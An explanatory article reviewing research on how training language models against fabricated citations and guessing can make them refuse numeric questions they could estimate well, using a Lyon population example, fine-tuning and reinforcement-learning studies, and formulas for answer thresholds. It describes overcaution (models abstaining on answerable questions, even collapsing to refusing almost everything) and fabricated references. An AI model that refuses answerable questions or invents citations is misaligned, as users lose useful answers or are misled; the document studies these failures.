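# When training against fabricated citations makes a model refuse uncertain numeric questions

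## Fabricated citations, uncertain numbers and two kinds of error

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. The author's name sounds right, the journal is a real one, and the article never appeared. A fabricated citation is a reference of this kind, or a reference to a real work whose author, title, year or identifier the model has invented. Developers train against the habit, often by teaching the model to abstain, which means declining a question because it does not know the answer well enough. (Models also decline requests because they are harmful. That is a separate behaviour with its own training.)

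Developers who train a model against fabricated citations intend to teach it not to invent references, but they cannot fully control what it learns. The same training examples also fit a broader lesson, "do not state details that you are unsure of". A model that learns the broader lesson may also decline to give numbers, including ones it could have estimated well.

Suppose that, early in a model's training, a user asks it for a journal article on the growth of Lyon around 1900, and it invents one, with an author, a volume and page numbers. The user then asks how many people lived in Lyon at the 1901 census, and the model answers "about 450,000". Its developers now train it against invented references. Asked for the article again, it replies that it cannot name one with confidence, which is an improvement. Asked for the population again, it replies that it has no reliable figure and gives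 no estimate. No known study has trained a model only against fabricated citations and then measured its refusals on numeric questions.

The lost answer, 450,000, was close. Musées Gadagne's *1853* (2020), a booklet from Lyon's history museum, gives 460,000 inhabitants for 1901, so the answer was about 2% too low. The museum rounds its figure and does not specify a census or whether the suburbs count. The question is also easier than it looks, because every census count from 1968 to 2023 in Urbalyon's *Lyon 1* (2026), a data sheet from the city's planning agency, is within 15% of 460,000. Someone who knew only the 2023 figure, 519,127, and gave it for 1901 would be 13% too high, if the two figures cover the same territory.

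### Why models guess

A developer builds a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which assigns high probability to similar text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example questions paired with the responses it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

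*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to both stages of training. For pretraining, it starts from a simpler task than writing, which is classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, since it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a cut-off can be counted as valid. The paper proves that the rate at which a base model generates errors is at least twice its misclassification rate, minus some correction terms. The model classifies well and rarely errs where true and false statements follow a learnable pattern, as in spelling, but it has to err where no pattern separates them.

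Birthdays are their standard case. Nothing about a little-known person makes one date likelier than the other 364. To estimate how many such facts the training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues borrow an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that turn up exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed altogether. They call this share the singleton rate, *sr*. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of the base model then satisfies

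err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays |E| is 364. With a hundred million training examples the second and third terms together come to about two percentage points, so if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model with δ near zero will get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

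A model is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The δ in the formula is a weaker measure, which compares the model's probabilities with the training text at a single cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because it would already have scaled probabilities up or down if that improved the fit to the text. A model that fits the text well will therefore make errors on arbitrary facts.

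A finished assistant can still avoid inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never invents anything because it uses only a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be close to useless as an assistant.

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because of how developers grade models afterwards. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and even a guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right earns a hundredth of a point on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. As an example of guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told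 it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. This creates an answer threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining.

The pretraining half of this account has stronger support than the grading half. It is a theorem that holds for facts that meet its assumptions. The grading half is an argument about incentives. Guessing is the best policy under a common scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues assume that developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess. They did not train one model under two grading schemes and compare the results.

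### How fine-tuning teaches the form of a reference

Supervised fine-tuning can make fabrication worse more directly. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, take an example from LIMA, a collection of carefully written questions and answers that many developers have used for fine-tuning. One answer supports the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate with the reference "(Klämbt, 2009)". Whoever wrote that answer had presumably seen the article. The model probably had not seen it often enough, if at all, to remember it, but training still pushes the model to reproduce the reference. The model can learn from this to put a surname and a year in brackets after a scientific claim, and can then do the same for other claims when it remembers no relevant article.

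To test whether such material does harm, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on original and edited versions of the same data. To make the edited version, they split the answers into single claims, measured how uncertain the model was about each before fine-tuning, and had a language model rewrite the answers without the most uncertain quarter of the claims. They then had the fine-tuned models write biographies and checked each claim. Llama, trained on all of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers from seven fields, got 50% of its claims right with the original data and 71% with the edited data. Qwen went from 50% to 54%.

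That is good evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar details makes a model less truthful, at least for models of this size. It does not isolate the effect of references, because the cut removed uncertain claims of every sort, and the Klämbt case illustrates the mechanism without measuring it. The answers also became less informative. When a second model compared them for informativeness, with instructions to disregard their truth, Llama's score fell from 15.6 to 10.0 and Qwen's from 47.5 to 39.7.

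Some of the deleted claims may be numerical. In Wu and colleagues' diagram of their method, an answer about Paris includes the claim that the city has over 3 million inhabitants. The cutting method deletes this claim as uncertain. An alternative method keeps the whole answer and appends a list of uncertain claims, including the population. Neither method replaces the figure with a looser one, such as "between two and three million", which the model might have been able to give with confidence.

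### How a reference differs from a number

A reference is meant to lead the reader to a particular work. A reference with the wrong surname, or with the right surname and a title that person never wrote, leads nowhere or to the wrong work. Smaller errors are sometimes harmless, because a search engine will find a real article despite a wrong page number. But no search can recover the source of an invented reference, however plausible its parts, because the work doesn't exist.

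An estimate can be wrong and still be useful. For someone who wants to know whether Lyon had fifty thousand people or half a million in 1901, 437,000 and 483,000, each 5% away from the museum's figure, are as useful as the correct number. The model can also give a less precise answer that is more likely to be true, such as "about 450,000" instead of "452,317", or a broader range such as "between 400,000 and 500,000". In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends that people who build products on fallible systems show a range or a rounded number where the system may make mistakes. References leave hardly any room for this kind of approximation. A model can say that biologists have studied the migration of glial cells, or name a journal in which to look, but neither answer is a citation.

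One trial by Kalai and colleagues shows how both standards can apply to the same answer. They asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. All three invented a title. ChatGPT gave the year as 2002, DeepSeek 2005 and Llama 2007. ChatGPT's year is wrong in a citation but is an excellent estimate of when Kalai finished his doctorate.

The difference comes from how much a model can infer about a fact it has not memorised. The theorem on rare facts assumes that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. That describes birthdays well, and roughly describes the link between a narrow scientific claim and the surname, year and volume number of the article that supports it. But a city's population is related to its population ten years earlier, the size of comparable cities and what the city is like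 today. A model that never retained the 1901 count can still estimate it from such facts, much as the reader could from the modern census. The error rate the theorem predicts is probably about right for the exact count, down to the last digit, but much too high for the first digit or two.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which sorts responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", is a "false trichotomy" because it ignores how large an error is. This matters little for references, but when the question is about a population, wrong answers of 450,000 and 45 million count as the same mistake.

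Some numeric answers, though, have to be exact, just as citations do. A phone number, patent number or article identifier that is 5% off refers to someone or something else. An error of 5% is also too large for some true quantities, such as a drug dose with a narrow safety margin or the vote share in a close election. The accuracy needed depends on how the user will use the answer, which is often unclear from the question. Someone who asks "What was the population of Lyon in 1901?" may be writing a caption, for which an approximate figure is enough, or compiling a census table, which needs the exact count.

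Still, references and uncertain numbers have much in common on the surface. Both are short, exact-looking strings inside a fluent sentence, and references also contain digits, in the year, volume and pages. Both often concern facts that appear once or not at all in the training text, so the model spreads its probability over many rival continuations. The measure of uncertainty that Wu and colleagues used compares the probability of the continuations that keep a claim's meaning with the probability of all those that make the same type of claim. If "450,000", "460,000" and "470,000" each receive a third of the probability, the measure will probably treat them as contradictory, as it would three rival surnames. The model would then count as very uncertain, although it has the population right to within a few percent.

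### Abstention, over-refusal and how to count them

Over-refusal means abstaining on a question that the model would have answered well enough under the stated scoring rule, so whether the refusal about Lyon was a mistake depends on that rule.

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions about city populations to a model and counts an answer as right if it falls within 10% of the truth. The model answers 60 of them, 45 correctly, and abstains on 40. The tester then makes it answer those 40 as well, and it gets 22 right. (The numbers are made up.)

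| Term | Meaning | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The share of questions the model answers | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Risk | The share of answered questions that it answers wrongly | 15 of 60, or 25% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | How often the model is right on the questions it refused, once the tester makes it answer them | 22 of 40, or 55% |
| Over-refusals | Refused questions that it would have answered well enough | 22 |

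If the tester demands the exact census count instead, perhaps one of the 40 forced answers counts as correct, and the number of over-refusals falls from 22 to one, even though the model behaved identically. A developer who applies the exact-match standard for references to population figures will see almost no over-refusal, whatever the model withholds.

Risk on its own is just as misleading. A model can reduce its wrong answers to zero by abstaining on every question, and a developer who tracks only false statements would record that as a complete success. Coverage would show that the model had answered no questions. (Interval coverage is a separate measure for answers given as ranges, and is the share of those ranges that contain the true value.) Calibration also differs from coverage, because a model can abstain far too often and still be well calibrated on the questions it answers.

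### What the developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and neither document makes silence the general response to doubt. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as a text that the company keeps revising and that sets default behaviours on honesty, factuality and much else. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Each rule in the Spec therefore has a level that determines who can override it.

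*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version and the level of each. "Express uncertainty", the rule for a model that is unsure, was a guideline, the weakest level, which the context of a conversation can override implicitly. The rule to avoid factual errors was one level higher, where overriding it takes an instruction from the user. A model can follow both rules by answering "about 450,000, though I am not certain". But if a grader counts any inexact number as a factual error, the higher rule favours giving no number.

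In the version of its constitution for Claude models published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge when it does not know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The invented article on Lyon's growth conveyed more confidence than the model had. The model's statement that it had no reliable figure conveyed too little confidence if the model could still have placed the city's population between 400,000 and 500,000.

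## How fine-tuning on "I don't know" spreads to questions the model can answer

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to express doubt. A common way of training a model to admit ignorance goes further and replaces its doubtful answers with "I don't know". Researchers have tried this mostly on trivia and exam questions, and it often makes the model decline questions it used to answer correctly. None of the experiments below concerned citations, but they show how refusals spread among broadly similar questions and suggest why.

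### The standard recipe

The recipe has four steps.

1. The developer puts a set of questions with known answers to the model and records one or more responses to each.
2. The developer compares the responses with the reference answers. If enough of them are right, the question counts as known to the model, and otherwise as unknown.
3. Known questions keep a correct answer. Unknown questions get "I don't know" as their answer.
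4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on both groups together.

This fits the refusals to what the particular model knows, which the people who wrote LIMA's answers could not do.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this training, kept the reference answer for every question in its main method. It took one response per question from the model, then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A training answer about Lyon might have read "460,000. I am unsure." A model trained this way still gives a figure, but it is also trained to state figures it did not know. The paper separately tested a variant that replaced the answer altogether. The results that later papers report for "R-Tuning" are for this variant.

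Zhang and colleagues also sorted questions without using reference answers. They sampled ten responses to each question and computed the entropy, u = −Σ p ln p, where p is the frequency of each distinct answer. They labeled the half of the questions with higher entropy "unsure". Ten different population figures have the same entropy as ten unrelated surnames, even if the figures are close together. Wu and colleagues' measure probably wouldn't distinguish the two cases either.

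In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a method called Idk-SFT, which replaces the answers to questions the model doesn't know with refusals. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, ten times each, and counted a question as known only if all ten responses were right. A question the model got right nine times out of ten therefore became an example of refusal. By this definition, the best of their trained models correctly answered or rightly declined to answer 79% of the test questions.

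They also reported that supervised fine-tuning made the model too cautious as a side effect. The more questions they labelled as unknown, the more it refused. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better, reduced the problem. For known questions, they marked a correct answer as better than "I don't know", so the training data included cases where refusing was the worse choice.

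Cheng and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. Earlier work found that this check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA, but it is much too strict for estimates. If the reference answer is 460,000 and a model answers "about 450,000" all ten times, it scores zero, and the recipe then trains it to say it doesn't know.

### The cost in correct answers

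*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest figures on how many correct answers a model can lose. Training with the standard recipe lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of queries typed into a search engine. Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it. On both sets the model lost more than a third of its correct answers.

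These figures probably come from Cheng and colleagues. They appear directly after a citation of that work, with no model named, and neither model in the citing paper's own results starts from 45.05% or 24.65%. Cheng and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7b-chat, so the drop most likely describes that model under the strict rule of ten right responses out of ten.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the recipe themselves on two models. They trained each on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, four-fifths of them with "I don't know" as the answer, and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers; the rest are refusals.

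| Right / wrong answers, % | Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 54.0 / 46.0 | 29.3 / 70.7 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Original model, told to say "I don't know" if it does not know | 37.0 / 21.7 | 20.8 / 38.6 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary answers only | 48.6 / 44.5 | 18.3 / 50.2 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 21.0 / 48.5 |
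| Standard recipe | 41.3 / 18.3 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |

Compared with the original model, the recipe reduced wrong answers by 20 to 43 points and right answers by 13 to 23 points. It teaches the model to distinguish questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, but not well. On TriviaQA, Llama-3 lost slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

Some of this loss has other causes. The researchers tested all the fine-tuned models with an instruction that invited them to say "I don't know", and the instruction alone lowered Llama-2's accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.0% to 37.0%. The recipe then raised it to 41.3%. In the other three columns, the trained model gave fewer right answers than the original model with the same instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with no refusals in the training data, also lowered accuracy. It reduced Llama-3's accuracy on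 Natural Questions from 40.3% to 21.0%, which accounts for most of the drop to 17.2% under the recipe. A drop in accuracy is therefore only a rough measure of over-refusal, and forced-answer accuracy is a better one.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two faults in the training data. They call the first static conflict. A model converts each question into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and questions it handles in similar ways tend to have similar representations. The recipe labels questions only by whether the model answers them correctly, so two questions with almost the same representation can receive opposite labels. If the model gives the exact census figure for Marseille in 1901 but misses the one for Lyon by 2%, the recipe trains it to answer the Marseille question and refuse the Lyon one, even though their representations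 may be very similar.

They measure the problem with the Conflict Rate for Similar Samples, or CRSS. Let U be the set of unknown questions and K the set of known ones, and let r be the representation of a question in the model's last layer. Then

CRSS = (1/|U|) · Σ_{i∈U} 1[ max_{j∈K} cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > τ ].

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Each unknown question scores 1 if its cosine with the most similar known question exceeds the cut-off τ, and 0 otherwise. CRSS is the average of these scores. If 300 of 1,000 unknown questions had a known question that close, CRSS would be 0.3. Even with τ at 0.97, Zhu and colleagues found substantial conflict across several models and datasets.

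CRSS describes the training data, and contradictory labels could in principle lead to wrong answers as easily as to refusals. The mix of examples probably determines which occurs. If a model cannot tell two groups of questions apart and four out of five examples are labeled "I don't know", refusing is the better guess for both groups.

Their remedy is to look at certainty as well as correctness. For open questions, they measure certainty by how similar the model's ten sampled responses are to each other. They argue that a small change in the representation can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas certainty changes gradually, so similar questions will have similar certainty. (Their appendix blames sudden jumps in the model's probabilities, but these also change smoothly. What can change suddenly is which answer has the highest probability.)

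### Labels that go out of date

The second fault is dynamic conflict. The developer sets the labels by testing the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change which questions the model answers correctly. If the model becomes able to answer a question partway through, the label for that question is still a refusal.

To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues used what they call rehearsal training. They briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, so that it learned no new facts, and then tested it again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, correctness rose for 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 questions that had started below 0.5, after rehearsal on 1,000 questions.

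That figure overstates the problem for open questions. On a multiple-choice question, correctness is the probability the model assigns to the right option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement even though the model still chooses the wrong option. On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled responses that are right, and only 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved, depending on the amount of rehearsal.

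The 69% may also partly reflect a change in confidence. The same counts imply that correctness rose for only about 13% of the MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above. If rehearsal made the model spread its probability more evenly over the four options, low values would rise and high values would fall even without any gain in knowledge. Dynamic conflict is plausible, but the evidence that it affects most unknown questions is weak.

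### How much filtering recovers

CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' method, filters the training data for both faults. It first drops unknown questions on which the model's correctness rose during rehearsal. Of the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain, then follows the usual recipe.

The certainty filter alone recovers some of the lost answers on open questions. For both models, it raised the share of right answers by about 4 points on TriviaQA and 5 on Natural Questions compared with the standard recipe. These gains reversed between a sixth and two-fifths of the drop the standard recipe had caused relative to the original model. Wrong answers also increased, by 2 and 5 points on TriviaQA and by 11 and 16 on Natural Questions. On the multiple-choice tests, the filter reduced right answers by 4 to 6 points, which is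 hard to explain if static conflict is a main cause of over-refusal everywhere.

With both filters, CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the standard recipe in seven of eight comparisons, and fewer wrong answers in seven of eight. The score that Zhu and colleagues use to rank models combines the two, and it improved in all eight because wrong answers usually fell faster. So CRaFT mostly makes the model refuse more often and choose its refusals better. A developer who wants to recover more of the lost right answers can use the certainty filter alone, but the model will also make more errors.

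The certainty filter could help with numeric estimates by keeping some of these questions out of the refusal examples, though nobody has tested this. A model that answers 450,000, 455,000 and 460,000 on successive attempts may score zero for correctness, but its responses are probably similar enough to count as fairly certain, so the filter would tend to leave the question out. This may not work, because the filter compares responses as text, and "450,000" may look about as similar to "45,000" as to "460,000".

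### Why a lesson in refusing reaches known questions

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, explain the spread through the mathematics of training. The loss on an example measures how improbable the model finds the target response, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest. A training step on example o changes the loss on another question u by approximately

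−η ⟨∇L(o), ∇L(u)⟩,

where η is the step size. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the loss on u then falls.

Training a model to respond "I don't know" to a question it cannot answer also makes it more likely to refuse a question it can answer if the gradients for that response to the two questions point in similar directions. The researchers calculated this influence for refusal examples from MMLU and found that an example's influence on unknown questions correlated at 0.886 with its influence on known ones. The examples that best teach necessary refusals therefore also tend to teach unnecessary ones. The researchers conclude that developers can reduce over-refusal but cannot eliminate it.

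GRAIT picks the refusal examples with the most influence on unknown questions, then gives more weight to those whose influence on unknown questions most exceeds their influence on known ones. The weighting is meant to prevent over-refusal, but it added only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of right answers. In all eight comparisons, models trained with GRAIT gave fewer wrong answers than models trained with the standard recipe, but also fewer right ones. On MMLU, for instance, Llama-3 got 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong with the standard recipe, compared with 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong with GRAIT.

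The choice of questions that keep their answers mattered far more than the weights. GRAIT normally uses the known questions that are easiest for the model. When the researchers instead used the known questions with the lowest correctness, Llama-3 got 64.0% of MMLU right and 25.3% wrong. The original model got 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, so the trained model kept nearly all the right answers and most of the errors. The researchers count this as a failure to learn refusal. For a developer worried about over-refusal, it suggests that a model keeps answering hard questions if its training examples include some answers to questions it can only just answer correctly.

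The same experiments show how much the damage depends on the training method. CRaFT's experiments on open questions updated all of the model's weights, while GRAIT used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. With LoRA, Llama-3 trained on the standard recipe answered 56.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45.4% in CRaFT. On Natural Questions, its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 25.1%, but over-refusal didn't cause the drop, because its right and wrong answers added up to 100%, meaning it refused nothing.

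### Leaving out the borderline questions

A developer could leave out half-known questions if they carry the most contradictory labels. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Purging the Gray Zone* with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's representation of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. A flat boundary separates the questions the model is predicted to get right from those it is predicted to get wrong. Questions far from the boundary are clear cases, while those close to it fall in the "gray zone", where the probe did little better than chance.

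An and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it to the rest. They kept only the quarter farthest from the probe's boundary and labeled each question with its answer or "I don't know", depending on which side it fell. On a 0-to-100 score that rewards both answering known questions and declining unknown ones, Llama-3-8B scored 77.1, up from 74.4 with the standard recipe, and Qwen3-8B scored 77.6, up from 75.0. The half of the score that covers known questions also rose, from 77.3 to 80.9 for Llama-3-8B, so the gain did not come from refusing more.

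Further tests on Qwen support the idea that borderline questions do harm. The model scored 73.2 when trained on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary and 74.6 when trained on a middle quarter. A simpler filter, which sampled ten responses per question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, reached 76.2. This filter achieved almost half of the improvement without access to the model's internal representations. Discarding too many questions also hurts, as the score fell to 68.1 when training used only the 6% farthest from the boundary.

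The gains are small, and An and colleagues still list over-refusal as an open problem. When they held the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers, a larger share led to both more right answers and more wrong ones. They have tested the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Many uncertain numbers probably fall in the gray zone. A model that can estimate Lyon's population to within 10% will, under exact matching, be right on some questions like this and wrong on others, with no clear pattern. Removing these questions keeps contradictory examples out of training, but it also leaves no example of what to do when the model can only approximate a figure. The remaining examples show only two responses, a plain answer and "I don't know".

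### Tracing abstention to single examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether developers can prevent unwanted abstention by finding and deleting the few training examples that cause it. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The calculation resembles the inner product in GRAIT, but corrects for the curvature of the loss.

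Researchers wrote 300 questions on which a model should abstain, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. Most had no known answer or a false premise. For each of four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention. They took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, changed those examples in one of three ways, and retrained the model from the same starting point.

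Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Models abstained more when Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with abstentions, and less when the new responses encouraged answering. For OLMo2-7B, the largest model, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 63%, compared with 50% when the same number of randomly chosen examples were rewritten.

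Changing how much an example counts had little effect in either this study or GRAIT. The results also suggest that deleting a few bad examples won't reliably fix over-refusal. The content of the examples matters more than their weight. A developer who replaces invented references with abstentions is rewriting responses in the same way, so even a small set of such examples could noticeably change how often a model abstains.

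It is less clear how far such a change spreads. In these experiments, abstention rose most on the two kinds of question the researchers targeted, and much less on subjective or underspecified ones. But some of the new abstentions were mistakes. The share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that fell on truly unanswerable questions dropped from 77% to 68%. Combined with the rise from 47% to 63%, this drop implies that unwarranted abstentions roughly doubled while warranted ones rose by about a third, although Luo and colleagues call the over-refusal minor. (This calculation treats their averages as if they came from a single test.) They did not examine whether the model had begun to withhold facts it previously gave correctly.

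## How penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to refuse everything

Reinforcement learning avoids the fixed labels that cause trouble in fine-tuning. Instead of sorting questions into known and unknown beforehand, the developer only decides how many points each outcome earns. Several research groups have used the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests as a training reward, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting points for a wrong answer. A rational test-taker would answer only when confident enough. In some experiments, though, models trained this way stopped answering almost all questions, including ones they got right about 95% of the time when forced to answer.

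### The answer threshold

Let λ be the deduction for a wrong answer and p the probability that the model's answer is right. Abstaining earns 0. Answering earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

which is above 0 whenever

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. Answering only above it is called Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with λ = 4.5 it is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. A model that is 70% likely to be right gains 0.4 points on average by answering when λ = 1, and loses 0.65 when λ = 4.5.

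Kalai and colleagues instead pick a threshold t and derive the penalty from it as t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses this rule as a training reward. It suggests a penalty of λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is 99% sure.

For a numeric question, p depends on how much error the grader accepts. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of placing Lyon's 1901 population within 10% of the truth and a 5% chance of giving the exact count. With λ = 4.5, it should answer if the grader accepts errors of up to 10% and abstain if the grader requires an exact match.

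### Why training can run past the threshold

The threshold describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained on this reward can drift towards refusing everything, even with the usual safeguard, an added penalty for departing from the original model. This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to the same responses.

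They treat the decision to answer as a switch with a setting v. The model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so v = 2 means that it answers 88% of the time and v = −7 that it answers about 0.1% of the time. Training pushes v up or down by an amount proportional to

σ′(v) · [m − β(v − v₀)], where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

Here m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the average gain from answering a question that the model gets right with probability q, v₀ is the original setting, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The reward pushes v by m, and the KL penalty pulls it back towards v₀ by β(v − v₀).

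For a hard question with q = 0.25, and with λ = 4.5, v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01, m is about −3.1, so v falls. By the time v reaches −7, the pull back towards v₀ has grown to 0.09, which is still far smaller than 3.1. Meanwhile σ′(v), which multiplies both forces, has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.0009, so the model keeps moving towards refusal, but ever more slowly. The two forces would balance only at about v = −310, where the model effectively never answers.

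The reward signal fades because a model that hardly ever answers gets hardly any feedback on its answers. The KL penalty fades too, which is less obvious because developers count on it to grow as the model strays. Here the divergence has an upper limit. Going from answering 88% of the time to never answering produces a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Che and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05, so the KL penalty for the whole change is at most about 0.1 points per question, compared with a penalty of 4.5 for one wrong answer. The divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, has no such limit and would keep the model answering some of the time, but developers don't normally use it.

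### What the collapse needs

If every question were as hard as this one, refusing would be right. The harm is to questions that the model can answer, and it needs three conditions, all of which Che and colleagues require at once:

1. Always answering loses points on average. In other words, the model's average chance of being right across the training questions is below the answer threshold.
2. The questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. In the analysis, this part consists of an internal signal with a limited range and a constant that is the same for all questions.
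3. Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with q = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with q = 0.95. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Because hard questions are also four times as common, they push the shared constant down about seventeen times as strongly as the easy ones push it up. The constant falls, and the model stops answering both kinds. If each question had its own setting, the model would keep answering the easy ones and end up close to Chow's rule.

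In theory, the model can recover by learning to give the internal signal more weight, until the easy questions stand out enough for it to answer them again. Recovery would be very slow, because the signal has a limited range and the feedback is weak.

A developer watching the reward would probably not notice the collapse. On the mix above, a model that always answers averages about −2.4 points per question, a model that never answers averages 0, and an ideal model, which answers only the easy questions, averages about 0.15. The reward therefore rises from −2.4 and levels off near 0, just below the 0.15 or so it would have reached if training had worked. Che and colleagues show that, under the simplest training method, the reward's remaining distance to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Coverage falls towards zero over the same period.

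The first condition may be common on hard factual questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark that scores answers with λ = 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Newer models may do better, and developers can choose easier questions for training.

### How GRPO replaces the penalty

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G responses to the same question, and each response gets an advantage,

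A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is its own reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, it gets a reward of 1, the group's mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong and λ = 4.5, the mean is −0.56, the standard deviation is 1.49, and the advantage is −2.65. A penalty of 100 would also give −2.65. In a group of G responses, a lone answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. The model then trains as if λ were 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5.

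For example, if the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the designed penalty pushes it towards abstaining while it still answers often. Once answers become rare, the effective penalty of 1 pushes it towards answering. The two pushes balance when very roughly one response per group is an answer, so how often the model answers such a question depends on the group size.

Even with the smaller effective penalty, the hard questions in the mix above outweigh the easy ones by a little over two to one, so the model still learns to refuse the easy ones. When all eight responses abstain, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers one time in a thousand, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some developers discard such groups and sample again, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected effect of the reward for each response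 sampled.

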